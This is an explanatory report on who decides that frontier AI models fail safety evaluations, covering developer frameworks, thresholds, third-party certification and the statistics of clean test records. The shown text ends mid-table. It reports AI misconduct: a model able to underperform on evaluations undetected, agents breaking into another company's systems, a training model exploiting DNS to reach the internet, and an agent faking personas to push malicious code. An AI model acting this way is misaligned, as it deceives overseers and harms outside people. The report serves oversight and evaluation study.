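# Who decides that an AI system has failed a safety evaluation

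## What it means for an AI system to fail a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous ability, behaves dangerously, or has safeguards that hold. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. As of early December 2026, the developer of a model usually also decides whether the results count as a failure. There is no general system for an outside body to examine frontier models and certify that they have passed or failed.

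Bipartisan bills in the US Congress would require independent audits and evaluations before release, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules on a Baker McKenzie blog. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take over both chambers in January. At the state level, California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A compliance audit, however, checks whether a company is meeting its obligations rather than ruling on a particular model.

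The remaining arrangements are voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies signed a White House document on September 29, 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" that commits them to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how enforcement would work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies have also been exploring a standards body of their own. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modeled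 on FINRA, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Both reports on the standards body date from September and describe a plan.

### From a test to a consequence

Four steps lie between running a safety test on an AI system and anything happening as a result, and different people can control each step.

| Step | What it produces | Who normally controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | Scores, transcripts and other raw results | The developer, or an outside evaluator to whom the developer gives access |
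| Finding | A statement of what the test showed, with its conditions and uncertainty | Whoever ran the test |
| Determination | A decision that the findings do or do not meet a stated threshold | The developer |
| Consequence | More safeguards, a delay, a restricted release, or no change | The developer, within whatever law applies |

Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, with the model's refusals switched off. The measurement is the number it answers correctly, which is 124. The finding adds the context needed to interpret that number: the model scored 62 percent, give or take about 7 points because the number of questions was limited; specialists averaged 40 percent on the same set; the model had web search; and nobody tried training it further on the subject. Someone must then decide whether the model failed, which here means deciding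 whether 62 percent on these questions shows that it could give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. That decision is the determination. Holding the model back or adding a filter for biology questions would be a consequence.

Deciding that a system has failed requires a threshold, which is a level of ability or risk, written down in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, which also specifies who decides whether a model meets them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines automated tests with deeper assessments by experts, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, which also found that much of the industry's testing remains inside the companies. The public learns the results mostly from system cards, the reports that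 developers publish with their models to describe their tests and conclusions. System cards can give little detail about how the developer reached a result, NPR found, and no common rules govern what goes into them.

A threshold described in words does not specify which score on which test would cross it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes a longer-term ambition to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as above it. Until someone does this for a given threshold, two competent people can accept the finding in the virology example and still disagree on whether the model has failed. The person with authority to decide is normally an employee of the developer.

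Developers sometimes hold back their own models for safety reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Each company imposed the delay on itself and could presumably have chosen a shorter one.

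Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which outside evaluators would decide whether a model poses an "imminent enumerated risk" and a court would have the final say on the consequence. The evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The department could then stop the model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The threshold is high, and the bill is an early private draft.

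In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive again asks Congress for legislation and lists testing and auditing among five principles for it (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his proposal as independent testing with government authority to block models deemed unsafe.

### Why "fail" depends on the kind of test

Evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour, and weak safeguards. Some also assess a company's safety procedures, and a company can do badly on that assessment even if none of its models misbehave. The meaning of "fail" depends on the kind of test. In a test for dangerous abilities, a model can fail the safety evaluation by succeeding at the tasks.

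An evaluation of dangerous abilities tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out those abilities. The AI Security Institute uses question sets, hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden "flag" on a target computer, long sessions with subject experts, and studies that compare people using a model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. A high score on these tests is evidence of danger, so a model that answers weapons questions correctly brings its developer closer to a finding that the model is dangerous. The institute also worries that someone might in future manipulate a model into failing such tasks on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is.

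A high score on an ability test is generally more trustworthy than a low one. If a model completes a difficult attack on a properly designed test, it has that ability, and the remaining question is whether the test resembles the real danger. Scores can also be too high, for instance when testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring. But a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it includes better prompts, extra software tools, further training, and ways to get past refusals. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to achieve what a determined attacker would.

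Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it works on a task on its own, including whether it lies or takes actions that nobody assigned to it. There is no natural score at which a model becomes too capable of lying, so a verdict depends on how often the behaviour occurs, how serious it is, and how closely the test resembles actual use. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that an independent tracker found large gaps in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models faring worst.

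A pass on a behaviour test is hard to interpret because the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe that nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific setting of the test. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing it in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

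The direction of the score reverses for safeguard tests, which check whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold up under attack. Testers try misleading instructions, role-play and simple repetition. A high score is good if it counts the attacks that the safeguards stopped. Some tests instead count the attacks that got through, which makes a low score better, so readers need to check what the score counts.

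A safeguard that stops nearly every attack may still not pass. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, which makes the safeguard 99.9 percent effective. If someone can make 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and developers close accounts, but a safeguard threshold still has to specify the attacker as well as the success rate. Anthropic made a related argument in a November 2026 paper described by Business Standard, saying that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in realistic use, where a user can change the context gradually.

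The same transcript can therefore count in opposite ways. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, a safeguard tester records a success, while an ability tester learns almost nothing and will try to get around the refusal. The significance of each result also depends on the other. A developer may find that a model has a dangerous ability and release it anyway because it considers the safeguards strong enough. "Failing" the ability test then means only that the model needs safeguards, and the case for release depends on how well someone tested them. An unreliable filter matters much less if the model has no dangerous abilities.

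### Who tests, apart from the developer

A small number of organisations do most of the outside work that comes up in disputes over frontier models.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether models can carry out complex tasks on their own; TIME traces it to 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI to found it.
- Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it.
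- Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, for autonomous action, and for weak safeguards.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is its American counterpart.
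- The European AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

The private evaluators can produce measurements and findings, but none of them has authority over a developer's determination, even those whose staff work inside the company. Government institutes can be in much the same position. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes the UK institute and Anthropic drawing different levels of confidence from the same evidence about whether newer models were safer. It concludes that the developer's interpretation determines by default whether a model ships.

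### Testing, certification and accreditation

Makers of boilers, toys and medical devices were arguing over who may vouch for a product long before AI companies were, and those arguments produced a standard vocabulary. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment is carried out by the organisation that provides the product. A second-party assessment is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. A third-party assessment must be carried out by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. NIST calls these three parties the supplier, the purchaser and an independent entity.

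Whether an evaluation is first-party or third-party depends more on who controls the work than on whose name is on it. Under ISO's definition, work by a hired consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. Contractors who attack a model's safeguards to the developer's instructions would also be first-party. An evaluator that picks its own methods has a better claim to be a third party, but the claim is weaker if the developer can dictate the evaluator's terms. Government bodies are harder to classify. The UK institute describes itself as a third-party evaluator, whereas ISO lists regulators that implement consumer-protection laws among its examples of second parties.

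ISO also separates activities that people often conflate in everyday speech. Testing establishes a characteristic of a product by a set procedure. A reviewer then considers whether the testing was adequate, and someone decides whether the product has been shown to meet the requirements. (ISO calls the testing stage "determination"; its "decision" corresponds to determination in the four steps above.) If the decision is favourable, someone may issue a formal statement of it, called an attestation. Attestation by a third party is certification, while a provider's own attestation is only a "declaration". A developer's announcement that its model falls below a threshold could be no more than a declaration.

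StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches* describes accreditation as a third party's formal statement that an assessment body is competent to do specific assessment work. A manufacturer may test its own kettle and declare that it conforms, but only a third party can certify the kettle, and an accreditation body vouches for the certifier. Developers and outsiders do plenty of testing on frontier AI, but the field lacks certification and accreditation. The closest thing evaluators have to common rules is AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" under which they disclose how they worked and any conflicts of interest. Adopting it is not accreditation, because no outside body has to judge whether the evaluator is competent.

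Under these definitions, nobody issues a certificate of failure. ISO allows a decision for or against the product, but an attestation can only state that the product has met the requirements. A failure therefore normally appears as a refused certificate or an adverse report. The certifier can refuse without showing that the product is dangerous, because it need only find that the applicant has *not demonstrated* that the product meets the requirements. A safety framework that calls for action only once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold reverses this burden of proof, so an inconclusive test favours release.

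It is unclear whether anyone could run such a scheme for frontier models. The AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Stosz similarly told NPR in the autumn of 2026 that it is hard to say at any given moment whether the evaluations are sufficient. On that view, a certifier that strictly applied the burden of proof would have to refuse many models without having found anything wrong with them.

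## How developers turn test results into a verdict

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Lawmakers increasingly base reporting requirements on these frameworks, although each company wrote its own. A useful framework lets a reader see how a model's test score leads to a decision about its release.

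OpenAI explains its procedure in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the thresholds and specifies who applies them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much of the same material to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published the latter in May, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

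Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 version still applies, with some later additions.

### OpenAI's procedure

The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a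 new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

A new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they give it the best software tools available.
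2. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attack on the model by human experts, or work by an outside evaluator.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways in which the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
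5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive has considerable control over the people who advise him. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can also decide without the group, since the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive in this chain, but the framework does not require the board to approve a release beforehand.

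OpenAI has since added reviews earlier in a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The first review matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many of these reviews the group sees.

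Who does the testing at OpenAI is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outsiders take part mainly when OpenAI invites them. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes part of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has now agreed to give deep access to its internal systems to four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses models during training. ITPro does not report that any of them will have a vote on a release.

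Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams, according to Business Standard, and reports separately on the safety of Gemini's content and on the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI writes one report on capabilities and one on safeguards, similar to a pair that Anthropic was already using in its framework.

### Where judgement enters

Developers first choose what to test. An automated test usually measures a stand-in for the danger, because testing the danger directly could mean letting a model help real terrorists. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages of creating a threat, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and include problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Someone at the company has to decide whether these stand-ins are close enough to the actual danger.

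Much can depend on which measure developers choose. In its recent proposal for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI wants AI developers to agree on capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published values for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

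OpenAI sets its pass marks, called indicative thresholds, before testing, which makes it harder to move them after seeing a score. But the framework does not include the numbers, so readers cannot tell how strict they are. The numbers also do not bind the advisory group, because OpenAI bases the determination partly on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group could therefore decide that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, even if its scores suggest otherwise.

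There are good reasons to let developers depart from a test score. A model may score well because the test questions leaked into its training data, or badly because one of its tools was broken. A company bound by the score would have to follow it even when its own experts knew the test was faulty. But the same freedom lets a company explain away a result it dislikes, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether it did.

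The pass marks for safeguards are looser still. For each safeguard, OpenAI's staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. A critique of the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also objects that the High threshold for hacking depends on a model automating attacks or the discovery of vulnerabilities, since a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it could replace them.

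OpenAI can also revise the thresholds and the rules attached to them. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides, as with models. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no part in its work, and stopped using the framework for risks from persuasion. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

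The same revision allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Fortune found safety experts split over the revision, with some commending OpenAI for publishing an updated framework at all.

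### Ruling a danger in and failing to rule it out

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that it lacks one. Many tests show neither, so the developer can say only that it "cannot rule out" the danger. This is a statement about the evidence and may be true even if the model is harmless.

What a test can show depends on how the task relates to the danger. Suppose a novice needs several kinds of help to make a biological weapon, including help with failed laboratory experiments. If a model is useless with failed experiments, even after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, that is good evidence that it cannot provide all the help the novice needs. But if the model is excellent at this task, the novice still needs the other kinds of help. OpenAI likewise says that some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score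 does not establish that it has.

By contrast, when a test consists of the dangerous act itself, one success is enough to show that the model can do it, but a model that fails 20 times may still succeed on a later attempt. A model that succeeds 14 percent of the time would fail 20 independent attempts in a row with probability 0.86^20, or about 5 percent. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence against a success rate a little below 14 percent, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

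Ruling out a danger is even harder if a model can hide its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has not claimed that the model does this unprompted. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers can respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a way to overcome it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on those abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

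When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it can treat the model as if it has. OpenAI says it has taken this precaution even without direct evidence that a model had reached a new threshold. It did so with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that it treated as High in hacking.

When a company makes a precautionary determination, it takes on the burden of proving that its model is safe, as a certifier would require. If doubt remains, the company treats the model more cautiously, which gives it a reason to improve its tests.

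However, OpenAI says it has done this but does not promise to do it every time. A precautionary determination is also a poor reference point for judging the next model, because the public learns which safeguards OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex but not whether the model could do what the High threshold describes. Precaution is relatively easy at the High level, where a company with suitable safeguards can apply them and release the model. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

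### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first had to face that possibility with Astra in August 2026. A model can reach the Critical threshold for hacking in two ways. It can, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

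OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring to all work in which the model acted on its own, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

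The determination came on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That score could not settle the question because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also discovered and used two zero-day flaws that were not part of the test.

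Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the user opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. This kind of evidence can show that a danger exists, because the model carried out a version of what the threshold describes.

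Applying the threshold still required judgement. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", while the examples in OpenAI's announcement concern browser software and an operating system. OpenAI had to decide whether success there showed that Astra could do the same across many critical systems. The company decided that it did, which was the less convenient answer because it was about to release the model.

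When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, there was no public standard for checking its safeguards at that level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, and the published version gives sample safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. Two days later it began releasing the model, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

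In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Afterward it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back certain larger training runs. It restarted a large one on August 28, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI had therefore strengthened its safeguards and resumed a large run before it formally announced the determination that was supposed to govern development.

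As evidence for the safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after bait targets outside its assigned task 56 percent of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, and filters and monitoring provided further protection. But the announcement did not give a refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so readers can't tell whether it did well enough.

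On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI qualified the evidence on Astra's behaviour, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Its tests had shown that Astra had the hacking ability, but they could not rule out bad behaviour.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI apparently shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it behaved badly in internal tests. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' account of the Wall Street Journal's report. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

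The main thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are based on abilities, and none sets a score for staying within an assigned task. OpenAI considers that behaviour when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It could therefore release Astra after declaring it Critical, yet withhold a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, without announcing that the model had crossed any new threshold. OpenAI's reason for withholding it seems sensible, but without a published pass mark outsiders cannot tell how badly the model did or what it would have to do to be released.

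An incident can also lead to a verdict without any formal test. On September 20, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Staff would then have to argue that continuing was safe, which is more demanding than finding no alarming test results. OpenAI described full safety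 cases as something to work towards and said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice.

### Anthropic's determinations and its changed policy

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It has also placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, below that threshold.

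The two statements about Mythos 5 can both be true, because a model could save a capable group a lot of time without enabling it to create the kind of new weapon CB-2 covers. The determination then depends on how much help is too much. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology raises the same difficulty, since one of its conditions is that a model "can enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

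A developer can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. A comprehensive rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

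A company can make a change like this without changing its tests. The same score can still lead to the same determination, but the company may now carry on where it had once promised to stop. Whether failing has any practical effect then depends partly on how far the company is ahead of its rivals, which has nothing to do with the model's safety.

There is a serious argument for Anthropic's change. If a careful company stops while others continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. OpenAI's rule on lowering safeguards in response to a rival rests on similar reasoning. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, as it does in a close race, so an exception for close races removes the promise when the company is most tempted to break it.

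Anthropic can still choose to pause, but a policy that allows a pause is much weaker than one that requires it. According to InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had decided on its recent six-week delay in training independently of any safety incidents.

### Should developers judge their own models?

The best argument for letting developers interpret their own tests is that they know the most about their models. They have the training data, source code, monitoring records and earlier versions of the model, and they can talk to the people who built it. As Business Standard notes, they can test a model during training and fix a weakness before release. They can also act quickly. OpenAI restricted internal work within days of its first worrying results on Astra, and an outside body that had to negotiate access would have struggled to act as fast.

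A developer's verdict can have value even though the developer has an interest in it. Developers are also responsible for what they release, and they have sometimes failed their own models to their own disadvantage. OpenAI declared Astra Critical, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. It argues that it accepts such disadvantages without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

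But the chief executive who accepts the remaining risk of a release has a serious conflict of interest, because he is also responsible for the company's commercial success and appoints the people who advise him on the risk. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of AI capabilities, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra "against its own interest". But it objects that OpenAI wrote the threshold, built the scale and did the assessment, and that nobody outside the company can compare the result with another developer's.

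The known cases of self-restraint are also a biased sample. A developer may announce that it has held back a model, or a journalist may find out, but a wrongly passed model may come to light only after an accident, if at all. The cases of Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra therefore show that OpenAI sometimes rules against its own models, but not how often it failed to do so when it should have. A developer also gets some benefit from declaring a model extraordinarily good at hacking, because customers learn that the model is extraordinarily capable.

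The argument from knowledge supports having developers run tests and explain the results. It gives less support to having them make the final decision alone, because they can share what they know with someone else. In November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar distinction between a safety claim and its confirmation. Its *Guardrails for growth* lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps to fill.

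Outside confirmation is also more important when a developer declares its safeguards sufficient than when it declares its model dangerous, because the first verdict clears its own product for sale. Calling its own model dangerous usually goes against a developer's interest, which gives the claim some weight. OpenAI made both declarations about Astra on the same day, and its claim about the safeguards most needed an independent check.

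## What evidence is enough to call a result a failure

Anyone who checks a developer's verdict first has to decide how much evidence is enough. Failing a system can take much less evidence than passing it, because a system with a long clean record may still be dangerous, and a single dangerous act can prove that it is.

### One dangerous act

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded such an act by accident in July 2026. It had told AI agents, models that work through a task on their own, to find a hidden flag on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused,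 and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had transcripts of the agent's actions and reasoning, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service. The transcripts also make it hard to see the actions as innocent. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning in which the agent plans when to post support from a second fake account "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

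This one example is enough to show that Mythos 5 can attempt a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. Later runs in which it behaved well would not change that. The example is a failure if the threshold is whether a model *can* do something. But a threshold for behaviour is more likely to be based on how often the model does it, and one example shows only that the rate is above zero.

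The test conditions also limit what we can conclude from the act. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and missing filters. There is good reason to doubt that a publicly available model would behave the same way, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but the model did carry out the attacks in the test.

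Mythos 5 may also have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, as it claimed in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study for AISI. They went back to the point just before the agent submitted its code, edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, and let it continue with simulated tools. The edits, up to 16 in all, indicated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

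Mythos 5 attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. Yet when they asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore seems a poor explanation for the attacks.

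### What a clean record shows

A pass usually depends on the absence of bad results, so the number of tests matters. If a system misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p at which a clean record would still occur at least 5 percent of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

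After 300 clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent. A bound of 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean runs. For the earlier example of an attack that failed 20 times, the same approximation gives 3/20, or 15 percent, and the exact bound is 14 percent. The bound means that a system with a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, not that there is a 95 percent chance of the true rate being lower.

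Even an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate may not be reassuring for a system that performs a million tasks, and even a single serious attack may be unacceptable.

The rule also doesn't cover conditions that nobody tested. The AI Security Institute found in its early work that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much the model could help in another. Repeating the first test, even a thousand times, would not measure the model's performance in the other area.

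Testers must also be able to notice a failure when it happens. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests where they were supposed to have no access, Anthropic searched a large group of transcripts for similar cases. A scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

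Dividing 3 by 9.2 million does not give a bound on the danger, because the search may have missed cases. The search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it missed none. A search that missed half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

### Ten of 122 runs

AISI's incident provides real numbers for working out a rate. AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs, or 8.2 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates compatible with such a count, is

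(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 10 of 122, it runs from about 4.5 to 14.4 percent, if the runs were independent.

The table applies three hypothetical pass marks, which allow unsanctioned action in at most 1, 5 or 10 percent of runs. A result fails if its whole interval is above the pass mark and passes if the whole interval is below it. The table also splits the runs by model. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of them. The remaining run with unsanctioned actions was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

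| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval | Pass mark 1% | Pass mark 5% | Pass mark 10% |
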